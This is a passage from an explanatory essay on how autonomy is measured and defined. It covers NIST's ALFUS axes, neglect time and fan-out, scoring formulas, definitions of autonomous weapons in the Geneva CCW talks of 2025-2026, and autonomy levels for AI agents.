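Averaging causes more trouble than the weights do. If a vehicle scores 2 for perception and 8 for tactics, the average is 5, but a vehicle that can't see the enemy gains little from good tactics. NIST suggests taking the lower score in such cases. Combining the axes raises the same problem. NIST considers three designs whose scores for mission, environment and independence are (5, 5, 5), (2, 5, 8) and (7, 2, 6). Each adds up to 15, but the last would probably be a poor choice for searching a collapsed building,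 because it can handle only very simple surroundings. NIST thinks a single index is probably oversimplified and leaves open whether the sum is useful.

The axes also overlap. A wall that blocks a search robot is part of the environment, but getting past it is part of the mission, so an evaluator could easily count the wall twice. The group considered merging mission complexity and environmental complexity but decided against it.

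Environmental complexity also depends on the robot as well as the place. A large vehicle can cross a ditch that would stop a small one, but it may be too wide for a bridge that the small one can use. One proposal was to divide the number of moves available to a robot by the number that serve its task. The ratio is one in a flat, empty field, where every move serves the task, and infinite where no move does. But the ratio can also be one on a bridge barely wider than the robot, so NIST added grades of difficulty based on how much clearance the robot has.

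The group discussed whether an ant has the same level of autonomy as a robot that needs no operator. It might on the axis of human independence, since nobody steers an ant. The NIST group leaned towards comparing systems only within a category, such as aircraft or urban vehicles, but did not settle how narrow the categories should be. It also conceded that scoring a whole vehicle might require breaking down every mission it performs in every environment, an enormous amount of work. The project was still unfinished when it moved to an SAE committee in January 2008.

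The framework seems most useful when users keep the score for each axis separate. NIST suggests comparing the scores a mission requires with the vehicle's scores, and treating a shortfall on any axis as a sign of risk. If the mission needs a 6 for environment and the vehicle has a 2, a high score for independence doesn't make up for the gap. This comparison still depends on sound scales, but nobody has to decide how to weigh independence against environmental difficulty.

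### How long an operator can look away

Measuring time can avoid much of this scoring. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich start from the idea that a robot should save its user attention. A robot's performance tends to decline while its user ignores it, so they measure its autonomy by its *neglect time*, the time until performance drops below an acceptable minimum.

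They imagine a robot that travels in whatever compass direction its user sets until it meets a tree or a rock, then stops and waits. If the field is larger but the obstacles are just as dense, the neglect time stays the same. If there are more obstacles per acre, the robot will usually have to stop sooner, even though the robot itself hasn't changed.

Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, pair neglect time (NT) with *interaction time* (IT), which is how long a person can expect to spend bringing the robot back to peak performance. Together these give the *fan-out*, the largest number of robots that one person can run. Suppose the robots are identical and work independently. Each goes through a cycle of length NT + IT and needs the operator for IT of it. With N robots, the operator has to fit N interactions into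 one cycle:

N × IT ≤ NT + IT

N ≤ (NT + IT) / IT

The table applies the formula to an invented robot in an open field and in a field full of rocks.

| | Neglect time | Interaction time | Fan-out | Robots one person can run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open field | 10 minutes | 2 minutes | 12 / 2 = 6 | 6 |
| Rocky field | 2 minutes | 2 minutes | 4 / 2 = 2 | 2 |
| Rocky field, with routes that take longer to work out | 2 minutes | 4 minutes | 6 / 4 = 1.5 | 1 |

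In the open field, the operator spends two minutes with each of six robots and returns to the first after it has run alone for ten minutes, just as it needs attention again. Among the rocks, the same operator can manage at most two of these robots, and only one if finding a way around the rocks also takes longer.

For a team of different robots, Crandall and colleagues check whether each robot's neglect time is long enough for the operator to deal with the rest of the team. An operator may be able to run three robots that can be left alone for long periods, but not if one of the three needs help every thirty seconds.

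Fan-out is an upper limit that people may not reach. Olsen and Goodrich point out that sending six robots after two targets is pointless, that robots starting from the same corner get in each other's way, and that an operator has to remember what each one was doing. Crandall and colleagues add that a robot's performance may keep falling while the operator catches up with what it has been doing. According to Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010), in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, the formula also leaves out false alarms and assumes that the operator moves from robot to robot in ideal order. Requests for help may arrive all at once, as they did at Waymo during the San Francisco power failure, and then the average neglect time is a poor guide to how long each machine will wait.

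Interaction time is hard to measure because most of the effort is mental, and an observer can't tell whether a person staring at a screen is thinking about the robot. Fan-out is easier to observe. Olsen and Goodrich suggest giving people more robots than they can handle and counting, at intervals, how many are working above the minimum. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood use measured fan-out and the robots' activity time to calculate the effort of interacting with them.

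Neglect time can mislead. If the compass-following robot travels at half speed, it takes twice as long to reach the next rock, so its neglect time doubles. The slower speed is a drawback if the task is to cross the field quickly, though it might help if the task is to study the rocks along the way. An operator who distrusts the robot will step in early, which shortens the neglect time if the evaluator measures it as the gap between instructions. A robot that takes its orders in formal logic might work alone for hours, but writing those orders could take its user more time than the robot saves.

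Even so, neglect time comes close to the statement "M is autonomous from Y for task T, in conditions C, at success rate p". The evaluator has to specify a machine, an operator, a task and an environment, although a minimum standard of performance replaces the success rate. But neglect time doesn't measure how much the machine is doing. A householder can neglect a thermostat for years, even though it does very little. NIST includes neglect tolerance as one possible measure of human independence, but covers the difficulty of the work in the other two axes.

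### The autonomy of a coffee machine

Beernaert, Bayrak and colleagues (2018), in *Framing the Concept of Autonomy in System Design*, put independence and difficulty into one formula. They think engineers should say that a system "operates autonomously", not that it is autonomous, because the answer depends on the task. A self-driving car, for example, might have one value for driving and another for parking. For a given task, they define autonomy α as

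α = I × (1 − e^(−C/λ))

Here I is independence, the share of all the interactions needed for the task that the machine initiates. C is the complexity of the task, which has no upper limit. λ is a benchmark for the most complex task that current technology can achieve. The part in brackets is zero for a task with no complexity and approaches one as complexity grows. Because the formula multiplies the two parts, a machine needs both independence and a complex task to score highly. Full autonomy would require an infinitely complex task, so no machine can reach it.

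Beernaert and colleagues use a capsule coffee machine as their example. They weight each interaction by its length in seconds. The machine accounts for 90 seconds of interactions with the water, coffee, capsule and cup, and the user for 35 seconds of fetching things, putting them in place and pressing buttons. The machine's independence is therefore 90/125, or 72 per cent. They give its task a complexity of 0.5 and set λ to 1, which makes the machine 28.3 per cent autonomous. They then imagine a machine that takes its own capsules and cups and chooses a coffee to suit the user. For this machine, independence rises to 98.2 per cent, task complexity to 1 and autonomy to 62.1 per cent.

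The decimals suggest more precision than the method has. Beernaert and colleagues acknowledge that they assigned the complexity values subjectively. The original machine would have scored 45.5 per cent if they had given its task a complexity of 1. Weighting by time also means that a machine can score higher by being slower. If the original machine took a minute to heat the water instead of 15 seconds, its independence would rise to about 79 per cent and its autonomy to about 31 per cent.

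The formula also assumes that the coffee is good enough. Beernaert and colleagues admit that a designer could make any system highly autonomous by giving it vast freedom and cutting off all outside involvement, though most systems would then work badly. Newer measures for AI agents avoid this problem by recording how often an agent succeeds at tasks of increasing difficulty.

The benchmark λ also makes autonomy relative to the state of technology. A system with an independence of 0.5 and a task complexity of 2.5 is 46 per cent autonomous when λ is 1, but only about 36 per cent when λ is 2. By this reasoning, the first washing machine that could run by itself was more autonomous when it was new than an identical one would be today. This fits the way people stop being impressed by machines, and it may help a designer compare a product with the best of its time. For judging whether a machine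 can finish a wash unattended, it would be better to hold λ fixed, since other inventions don't affect that ability.

### Autonomy from other machines

Neglect time and the human-independence axis count only help from people, but a machine may also depend on other machines. Brainov and Hexmoor's 2001 workshop paper, *Quantifying Relative Autonomy in Multiagent Interaction*, sought to measure an agent's autonomy relative to others. NIST cites the paper and credits Brainov and Hexmoor with separate terms for autonomy of preference, choice and decision, which it considers compatible with its own framework.

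How often a robot's choices stand depends on who can override them. Suppose a warehouse robot chooses 100 routes in a shift. The dispatcher changes five, and other robots with right of way force it to change forty. Its choices stand 95 per cent of the time against the dispatcher and 60 per cent of the time against the other robots. These figures are more useful separately than averaged. Given the first, the dispatcher could safely ignore the robot for long periods, but an engineer who wanted to run it in a building with no other robots, or with twice as many, would need the second.

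The count is crude because it gives a two-metre detour the same weight as a trip to the wrong loading bay. It also leaves out who decided what the robot should aim for. The dispatcher might let the robot choose every route but require it to prefer safe routes to quick ones. The robot would then presumably have more autonomy of choice than of preference.

### A score before anyone knows the mission

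An army may buy a vehicle before it knows where to send it. ALFUS is little help then, because its scores depend on a particular mission. RoboticLab's teaching page *Autonomy levels* notes that planners and designers sometimes need to forecast how an autonomous system could perform. The *non-contextual autonomous potential*, or NCAP, is meant for this. Durst, Gray and Trentini proposed it for ground vehicles in *A Non-Contextual Model for Evaluating the Autonomy Level* (2011). In *Development of a non-contextual model for determining the autonomy level* (2013), they extended it to unmanned systems in general.

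Engineers calculate NCAP from component tests and development tests of each part of the vehicle's control architecture. They combine the results into one number that places the vehicle between fully non-autonomous and fully autonomous and describes its capabilities at that level. The number does not depend on the outcome of any mission. As RoboticLab explains, a robot that fails its mission without help has the same autonomy level as if it had succeeded. Müller's definition has a similar consequence.

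NCAP measures potential, much as a test bench measures an engine's power before anyone knows where the lorry will go. It is compatible with the relativity thesis, because whether a vehicle can complete a given mission alone still depends on the mission. But it counts against the stronger claim that autonomy lies only in the interaction between machine, work and situation, because engineers can evidently measure something relevant in the machine before assigning it any work.

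The tests cannot be wholly free of context either. Engineers have to choose an object, a distance and a level of light to test a camera, and a set of routes to test route planning. If all the test routes run through forests, the score will favour vehicles that are good in forests. Assumptions about likely missions therefore affect the final score through the choice of tests and the way the engineers combine them, even though the score does not specify a mission.

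Another weakness of component tests is that good parts may not make a good system. A vehicle might have a sharp camera and an excellent route planner but still hit a tree because the picture reached the planner too late. NIST warned that a collection of isolated functions might not make a system autonomous.

The measure that Goodrich and colleagues call "absolute autonomy" has the same limit. They simulate a robot that has to reach the far corner of a 17 by 17 grid. In one run it moves in the intended direction only 40 per cent of the time. Its program steers it back towards a square near the start because it is too likely to hit a wall in the narrow passages ahead. Its *fulfilment*, the share of its possible courses that reach the goal, is therefore low. In another run it moves as intended 90 per cent of the time, has more time and gives more weight to distant rewards, and its fulfilment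 is high. All three settings changed together, so the comparison doesn't show how much each one mattered. Even this "absolute" measure can't be calculated until someone specifies a grid, a goal and a deadline.

Durst, Gray and colleagues, who had developed NCAP without reference to mission, later took the mission into account. Their 2014 paper, *A Framework for Predicting the Mission-Specific Performance of Autonomous Unmanned Systems*, proposes a measure that predicts how well a system at a given autonomy level will perform on a given set of missions. They calculated it for a drone tracking a target and compared the result with field tests. The framework keeps the autonomy level separate from the predicted performance, so a planner can use either without confusing the two. They also observed that the unmanned-systems community had not validated and adopted any of the many proposed methods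 as its definitive measure of autonomy.

A rating from the design stage may also stop matching the machine once it is in use. *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior* (2024) addresses the problem that designers can specify a level of autonomy but operators cannot measure it in the field, where the system may have more or less than intended. The paper proposes predicting the level from the system's behaviour. This would help someone without access to the design, but an observer can judge only the behaviour that the situation brings out, so someone who watched the compass-following robot cross an empty field would not learn that it stops at the first rock.

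## Autonomy in the critical functions of weapons

Diplomats and lawyers who discuss autonomous weapons mostly ask who or what selects the target and who or what attacks it, rather than trying to score the whole weapon for autonomy. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes respect for the law of war, calls selecting and attacking targets the *critical functions*.

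The ICRC took this approach at a meeting of experts in 2014. There was no internationally agreed definition, so for the purposes of the meeting it defined autonomous weapons as those with autonomy in acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets. By its second expert meeting, in 2016, it had shortened this to "any weapon system with autonomy in its critical functions", which the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe later quoted in a draft resolution. The ICRC adds that such a weapon can select and attack targets without human intervention. In its definition, "select" also covers searching for or detecting, identifying and tracking a target, and "attack" covers using force against a target, or neutralising, damaging or destroying it.

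Sophistication would have been a poor basis for defining these weapons. The robots of 2014 could perceive little of their surroundings, adapted badly to unexpected changes and worked only in simple environments. A definition that required anything like human reasoning would have covered no existing weapon, although some weapons already picked their own targets.

International humanitarian law requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. People apply these rules when they choose a target and decide whether to attack it. Software that only flies an aircraft around a storm, however sophisticated, makes neither decision.

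At the 2016 meeting, the ICRC also defended its broad definition. The definition includes some weapons that armed forces have used for decades, so lawyers can examine what makes those weapons acceptable and whether the same would be true of new ones.

### Scharre and Horowitz, and the US directive

Paul Scharre, who had led the Pentagon working group that drafted the US policy on these weapons, and the political scientist Michael Horowitz tried to clear up the vocabulary in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2015). They found that people used "autonomy" in three senses:

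- *The command relationship between person and machine.* The machine may have to wait for a person's approval, or act while a person watches and can stop it, or act when nobody can step in.
- *The complexity of the machine.* People tend to call a simple device automatic, a more elaborate one automated and a very elaborate one autonomous.
- *The type of decision the machine makes*, such as which way to fly or what to shoot.

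A machine can rank high in one sense of autonomy and low in another. Scharre and Horowitz compare a land mine with a toaster. The two are similar in complexity and in their relationship to people, since both work by simple switches and neither needs a person once it has been set. They differ in the decision they automate, which is when to stop heating bread for the toaster and when to explode for the mine. Scharre and Horowitz conclude that it is meaningless to call a machine autonomous without naming the task or function. This is half of the thesis that autonomy is relative to task and situation, and the half about situation caused trouble later.

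The ICRC's definition combines the command relationship with the type of decision and leaves out complexity. It also leaves out accuracy, since a weapon that always picks the wrong target still selects and attacks without help. This suits the definition's purpose, which is to decide which weapons may need rules, because an inaccurate weapon needs them at least as much as an accurate one. In a measure of self-sufficiency, leaving out accuracy would be a serious gap.

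The US Department of Defense uses a similar definition in its Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and updated in 2023. The current version defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*, 2026). According to *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, the 2012 version used "human operator". Sari (2026) points out that the directive defines an operator as a person, so the deletion of "human" matters less than it might seem to.

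The directive also defines *semi-autonomous* weapons, which engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Such a weapon may find and track possible targets, rank them for the operator and steer itself to the one the operator picks. A homing missile that a pilot fires at a particular aircraft is semi-autonomous no matter how elaborate its guidance is.

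The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that, contrary to a number of news reports, US policy does not prohibit developing or using lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's directive does require that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*, which calls this a flexible standard. The standard has to be flexible, since a level of judgment that is appropriate for shooting down a missile may not be appropriate for attacking a building.

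### Which weapons the definitions cover

The table applies the two definitions to several weapons.

| Weapon | Who or what selects the target | ICRC's definition | US directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone that flies itself but fires on command | A person | Outside | Outside |
| Ship's close-in defence gun with an automatic mode | The gun | Inside | Inside |
| Loitering munition whose operator picks the target on a screen | A person | Outside | Outside (semi-autonomous) |
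| Loitering munition that searches an area for any enemy radar | The munition | Inside | Inside |
| Land mine | Nobody, or the mine | Inside on a broad reading | Outside, because the directive exempts mines |
| Software that proposes targets for approval | A person, at least formally | Outside | Outside |

The drone shows that the definitions have little to do with sophistication. It may take off, navigate and land in bad weather without a pilot, which is far more than a mine can do. It is autonomous from its operator in flying, but not in selecting or attacking targets.

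A close-in defence gun such as the US Navy's Phalanx is a ship's last protection against an incoming missile. In automatic mode, its radar searches for fast objects heading towards the ship, and the gun tracks them and fires without waiting for approval, because a missile may be only seconds away. Sailors can stop it, which in American terms makes it an *operator-supervised* autonomous weapon. If they choose a mode in which they approve each engagement, they select the targets themselves. Both definitions still cover the gun in this mode, because they depend on what a weapon can do, and the gun can still select targets.

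Bullfrog, a newer gun system that the US Marine Corps selected in July 2026, is harder to classify. JURIST gives it as an example of an autonomous weapon already in the field, and describes it as detecting and tracking aerial threats such as drones and automatically aiming firearms at them. But aiming is separate from firing, and if a marine has to pull the trigger each time, the gun is semi-autonomous at most.

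A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area before diving into its target. The term applies whether or not the weapon is autonomous. Some models send video to an operator who chooses what to hit. Others, such as Israel's Harpy, search for radar signals and attack the source without an operator's approval.

Opinions differ most about the land mine. Al Qubaisi (2025), in *Governing Lethal Autonomous Weapons in a New Era of Military AI*, counts anti-personnel and anti-vehicle mines among existing autonomous weapons because they function independently through a trigger. The Parliamentary Assembly takes the ICRC's definition to exclude automatic systems, but the words it quotes don't require this, and the ICRC has generally held that automated and autonomous weapons raise the same legal questions. A better reason for excluding mines is that a pressure plate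 can't tell a soldier from a farmer or a falling branch, so it seems strained to say the mine selects any of them. However, this inability is also people's main objection to mines.

Software that proposes targets falls outside the definitions as long as a person decides on each one, even if that person gives the decision little thought. If a program proposes 120 targets an hour to one officer, she has thirty seconds for each, including the time to look at the picture. If she rejects almost none of them, an observer may question what her approval adds.

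CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the debate is wrong to focus on the drone or the munition, because software can now combine data from many sensors, assign targets and determine when and what to strike. On this account, the software that commands a weapon selects and engages targets as much as the weapon does, so a definition should cover it even if it runs on a computer far from the battlefield. This seems right for software that sends orders directly to armed drones, but less convincing for software that only advises. JURIST describes the Maven Smart System, which the Pentagon is adopting to connect its operators with sensors and algorithms, as a link that can fit into any process of warfare. Whether Maven is part of an autonomous weapon would therefore depend on what each unit connects it to and whether somebody still has to approve the strike.

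### The text negotiated in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols restrict weapons such as mines, incendiary devices and blinding lasers. In 2023 the parties asked a group of government experts to agree on "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding.

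Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* describes a week of talks in which one of the most debated issues was whether to add "identify" to the functions in the chair's draft, which mentioned only selecting and engaging a target. The word was added, and GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft of 18 December 2025, describes a lethal autonomous weapon as an integrated combination of weapons and other components that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator".

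Under this definition, a weapon still counts as autonomous in its critical functions if an operator sets the parameters of the target. Otherwise hardly any weapon would qualify, because somebody always has to tell a weapon what to look for. The people who launch a radar-hunting munition, for example, specify the kind of signal it should attack but don't know which radar it will find.

The group adopted its final report in the early hours of 5 September 2026, after a week of long argument over the same description, by then paragraph 25. The most important change since December, as delegates discussed it, would exclude a weapon if people had already determined the specific target, or "specific group of targets", that it was to engage. The excluded category closely resembles the American category of semi-autonomous weapons.

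A few hours before the group adopted the report, the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, recorded how the group understood the current wording. According to the United Nations' machine-made transcript, he stressed the words "is capable of", which had replaced "can". The description applies to a system because of what it is capable of doing, regardless of the purpose it was designed for or its primary function. The group had considered proposals to use those criteria and not adopted them. He also explained that a "specific group of targets" is one that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. If they choose only a class of targets, and the system works out which objects in that class to attack, the system still fits the description.

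A commander who sees six tanks on a road and launches a munition at that column has chosen a specific group of targets. If she instead programs the munition to attack any tank it finds in the valley, she has chosen a class of targets.

This exclusion seems hard to reconcile with the emphasis on capability. The munition in both cases could be the same model, with the same ability to search a valley. If capability is the test, the description would cover the munition however she uses it, but the exclusion seems to depend on what she decided before the attack. The experts may have meant to exclude only weapons that cannot do anything else, but then the exclusion would hardly help armies that own more flexible weapons.

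In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a set of session transcripts, the chair defends "specific group of targets" as a deliberate choice of words. The transcript of the next sitting records that Bangladesh preferred "group of specific targets", so that a person would have to determine every target in the group. Ireland called the exclusion a loophole. The longer a weapon operates and the further it travels, the less reliable the operator's original assessment becomes. Six tanks, for example, may have scattered by the time the munition arrives, or their crews may have surrendered. Brazil proposed tying the exclusion to the time and circumstances of the attack, and Ireland, Panama, New Zealand and Nigeria spoke in favour.

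Other parts of the draft became weaker. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version does not refer to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, and that it mentions only international humanitarian law, whereas earlier drafts covered all international law. Human Rights Watch attributes the weakening to states including Russia and the United States. Two days earlier, the chair had already removed a paragraph from his own draft. The December version of that paragraph told states to refrain from making, acquiring or transferring weapons that cannot comply with the law. According to the United Nations transcript for the day he removed it, he explained that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and that "should"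 risked watering down duties that states already had.

In Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, a campaigner said that states had substantially diluted the text "in the last hours". AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported the next day that the agreed text had not yet been published, so the public could not immediately check this claim. Still, Human Rights Watch considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiations. The text kept a description of the weapons and affirmed that compliance with the law requires human control and judgment.

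### Vague words and old weapons

Critics of these definitions complain that "select" has no clear meaning. A commander who chooses a valley, a type of vehicle and a two-hour period has already done much of the selecting before the munition finds anything. In den Bosch's explanation helps in this case, because under it the question is who determines the individual objects of the attack. It doesn't help with a mine, which determines nothing in advance and explodes under whatever presses on it.

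"Identify" is also hard to define. It might mean distinguishing a hot object from a cold background, or recognising the object as an enemy tank. The ICRC treats identifying as part of selecting, but the negotiated text lists it separately. A state could therefore argue that a weapon that reacts to anything warm doesn't identify its targets and is exempt.

South Africa wanted to go further and insert "positively" before "identify". Its delegate hoped the word would add certainty and reliability, which would help with questions of accountability. It would probably have had the opposite effect, because a weapon that often mistook buses for troop carriers could not positively identify its targets. It would therefore fall outside the description and escape the rules for weapons that meet it. It would be better to make reliability a requirement of the rules, so that an unreliable weapon would violate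 them.

The word "lethal" causes a similar difficulty. South Korea proposed describing the weapons as engaging targets "with lethal force" or causing death, to satisfy delegations that wanted clearer wording. Panama replied that "lethal" has no legal basis in international humanitarian law, which also protects civilians from injury and protects civilian objects. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, argues that lethality is an effect of a weapon, not a characteristic of it. The same gun can shoot down a drone or kill a pilot, so whether it is lethal depends on what it hits. The December draft sensibly kept the word but added that a weapon still belongs to the category even if someone can use it without killing anyone.

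Another complaint is that the definition covers weapons that navies and armies have had for decades. How common autonomous weapons are depends heavily on whether these count. The Congressional Research Service describes lethal autonomous weapons as a special class that is not yet in widespread development. Al Qubaisi, who defines them in nearly the same words, writes that defensive systems are the most common kind already in use.

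The experts' text describes the weapons separately from the rules about them, so defining a weapon as autonomous does not ban it. The objection would be strong if it did, because a ban on every weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself would deprive ships of a defence against missiles and save few civilians. France supported paragraph 25 because it makes no judgment about what states should prohibit or restrict. Brazil and the 38 other parties it spoke for wanted two tiers, with bans on some systems and regulation for the rest. The December draft also left states the option of excluding certain types of system later. The ICRC can therefore accept that a close-in defence gun is an autonomous weapon and still think it should be legal.

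A list of a weapon's functions leaves out the situation in which it is used, which also affects whether its use is acceptable. The gun is acceptable at sea, where it fires at a narrow class of fast objects for a short time, with few civilians nearby and sailors on watch. Using it in the same mode beside a civilian airport would be reckless, even though its functions and its autonomy from the crew would be the same.

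Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) reject the idea that one strict protocol for human control could suit every autonomous weapon, from systems that look for targets of opportunity in towns to defences against rockets. They think milder control might be enough for certain defensive weapons and for other weapons in very limited environments. They are just as critical of a Dutch approach that, as they read it, leaves a weapon unrestrained after people have deployed it, especially where civilians are present.

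### Limits on targets, place, time and scale

As a remedy, the December draft asks states to ensure that those responsible for a weapon can adequately anticipate and control its effects, including by limiting the types of targets, how long the weapon operates, the area it covers and how many engagements it may undertake by itself. A separate clause confines the weapon to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

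These limits work much like the operational design domain of a driving feature. The definition specifies the task (selecting and attacking) and the party from whom the weapon is autonomous (the operator), while the limits specify the conditions. A reliability requirement, which the final text no longer mentions, would have concerned the success rate. An important difference from cars is that an enemy has good reason to push the weapon out of its domain, for instance by using decoys or moving its own vehicles into civilian traffic.

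The limit on target types has the clearest rationale. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes using autonomous weapons only against objects that are military *by nature*, such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. Many other objects are legitimate targets only because of their current use. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying civilians. A weapon that had the bus on its target list in the morning might strike it in the afternoon, when the law protects it again. A warship's status doesn't depend on its current use, so a list of such objects stays accurate for longer.

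Even then, the restriction isn't enough. A tank is still a tank when its crew is trying to surrender or when it is parked next to a school, but whether an attack on it would be lawful depends on such facts. Limits on time and place address this problem. A commander can have a fairly good idea of what a munition might meet if it searches an empty stretch of desert for twenty minutes, but not if it searches the outskirts of a city for two days. A short time limit is also the best reply to Ireland's worry, since it leaves the original assessment less time to go out of date.

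A cap on engagements limits the harm from a wrong assessment. If a hypothetical weapon misidentifies one target in fifty and may attack twice before a person reviews the results, the expected number of wrong strikes is 2 × 0.02 = 0.04. If it may attack 200 times, the expected number is 4. These figures understate the danger because the errors may have a common cause. A weapon that mistakes one kind of farm vehicle for a rocket launcher will probably do so every time it encounters one.

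The ICRC would ban autonomous weapons against people. Its proposed text would prohibit weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents people. The quoted wording is almost identical to the definition of anti-personnel mines in the 1997 treaty banning them, so the ICRC's proposal would cover mines whether or not they "select" anything. The ICRC finds it hard to envisage realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of unlawful strikes on civilians, or on combatants who are wounded, sick or surrendering. It also fears that police forces and criminals would acquire such weapons. The draft that went to the experts in July 2026 included neither the ban nor the restriction to military objectives by nature, and the ICRC thought these omissions significantly undermined the text.

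The US directive also takes account of circumstances. It normally requires senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before use, but it exempts operator-supervised systems that strike objects, not people, to defend a staffed ship or base against sudden or massed attacks. In this exemption the Pentagon specifies a type of target, a place and a form of supervision, much as the ICRC does. The two disagree more about who should set the limits than about whether circumstances matter.

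### The dispute over a treaty

The review conference of November 2026 had to decide what to do with the experts' text. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. About 100 countries supported binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this approach. Decisions under the Convention need consensus, so a single state can block a proposal.

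The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November with a compromise. Anews reports that a group of experts has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should be a binding protocol. The conference president explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* that the parties settled on "develop" after some delegations objected to "negotiate". The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a significant achievement and said that a binding instrument was still possible, but the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

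Supporters of a treaty argue that it is urgent and that states need common rules. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting in September, Austria warned that many different national approaches and interpretations could undermine international law. It also doubted that another round of discussion would resolve what the last one had left open. Bangladesh argued that states limit weapons when doing so makes them safer, and that if they wait, strategic realities may overtake the agreement they have reached so far. The African states that belong to the Convention also wanted negotiations, but on terms that would still let states lawfully acquire technology for their defence. Ahead of the conference, Human Rights Watch (2026), with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, called for a one-year mandate and argued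 that these weapons threaten to erode accountability for unlawful killing.

Russia holds that existing humanitarian law applies in full to weapons that use AI, and that nobody has given a convincing reason to restrict them further in advance. It also thinks these weapons could reduce the harm war does. Russia accepts that human control is an important safeguard, but wants each state to decide on its forms and methods. The United States likewise prefers national guidelines to binding international rules, according to Reuters, and sought flexibility in how the text treats human judgment. It also has a military interest in these weapons. The Congressional Research Service explains that they could keep working where an enemy has cut or jammed communications, which would make a weapon that waits for approval useless.

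Turkey, which also opposes a binding instrument, joined the September consensus on the understanding that the text creates no new legal standards and does not require constant, direct human control throughout a weapon's use. At the September meeting, the UK and China welcomed the experts' report but did not ask for a treaty. Both wanted the work to continue within the Convention, and China hoped for a mandate everyone could accept.

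The opponents are right that existing law applies to these weapons, and the supporters don't claim otherwise. Much of the experts' text repeats that law, including the rule that nobody may use a weapon whose effects they cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. The two sides disagree about whether this general rule is specific enough. It requires a commander to be able to foresee what a munition will hit, but it doesn't specify how many hours the munition may search or whether a bus may be on its target list. If each state answers such questions for itself, one army could allow a search of twenty minutes and another a search of two days with the same weapon, and both could claim to be following the law. A treaty could set common limits, though only for the states that joined it, and negotiators would have to find limits that suit both a ship's gun in mid-ocean and a munition over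 a town.

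## Rating a whole AI agent by one level

Definitions of autonomous weapons name two functions, selecting and attacking targets. A general-purpose AI agent has no such fixed functions, and most scales give the whole agent a single level, usually between zero or one and five. Depending on the scale, the level may describe the model, the product a developer built around it, one session with a user, or a single task.

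### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. Their five levels follow the user's role:

1. *Operator.* The user plans the work and makes the decisions, and the agent helps on request.
2. *Collaborator.* The user and the agent both plan and do parts of the work, and the user can take over at any time.
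3. *Consultant.* The agent leads and asks the user for advice and preferences.
4. *Approver.* The agent turns to the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential.
5. *Observer.* The agent involves nobody. The user can read its logs and press an emergency off-switch.

Feng and colleagues illustrate all five levels with the same model, tools, computer and request. The user asks the agent to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At level 2, the agent reports that an article is behind a paywall, and the user decides what to do. At level 4, it asks for passwords at login screens and ignores any other article it cannot open. At level 5, it keeps trying solutions or changes its plan to avoid the obstacle.

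The agent's abilities stay the same at every level, so the scale measures self-directedness, and mostly the freedom that a developer grants. Feng and colleagues call the level a design decision, separate from capability. They also distinguish autonomy from *agency*, which depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, but a lot of autonomy if it runs unsupervised in the background all day.

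The illustration works well because the task and the situation are fixed. Products are harder to rate. Feng and colleagues class OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a computer for its user, as level 2 without naming a task. But a shopping agent might choose a brand of rice without asking, consult its user about a birthday present and wait for approval before paying. Its user would be an observer, a consultant and an approver in a single session. Feng's levels seem to describe part of a session better than a whole product.

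### Certifying and testing a level

Feng and colleagues propose that independent bodies issue *autonomy certificates*, digital documents that state the highest level at which an agent may operate. A developer would submit a working agent with an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent stays at or below the claimed level. The certifier would also run its own tests. It might be the UK AI Security Institute or METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

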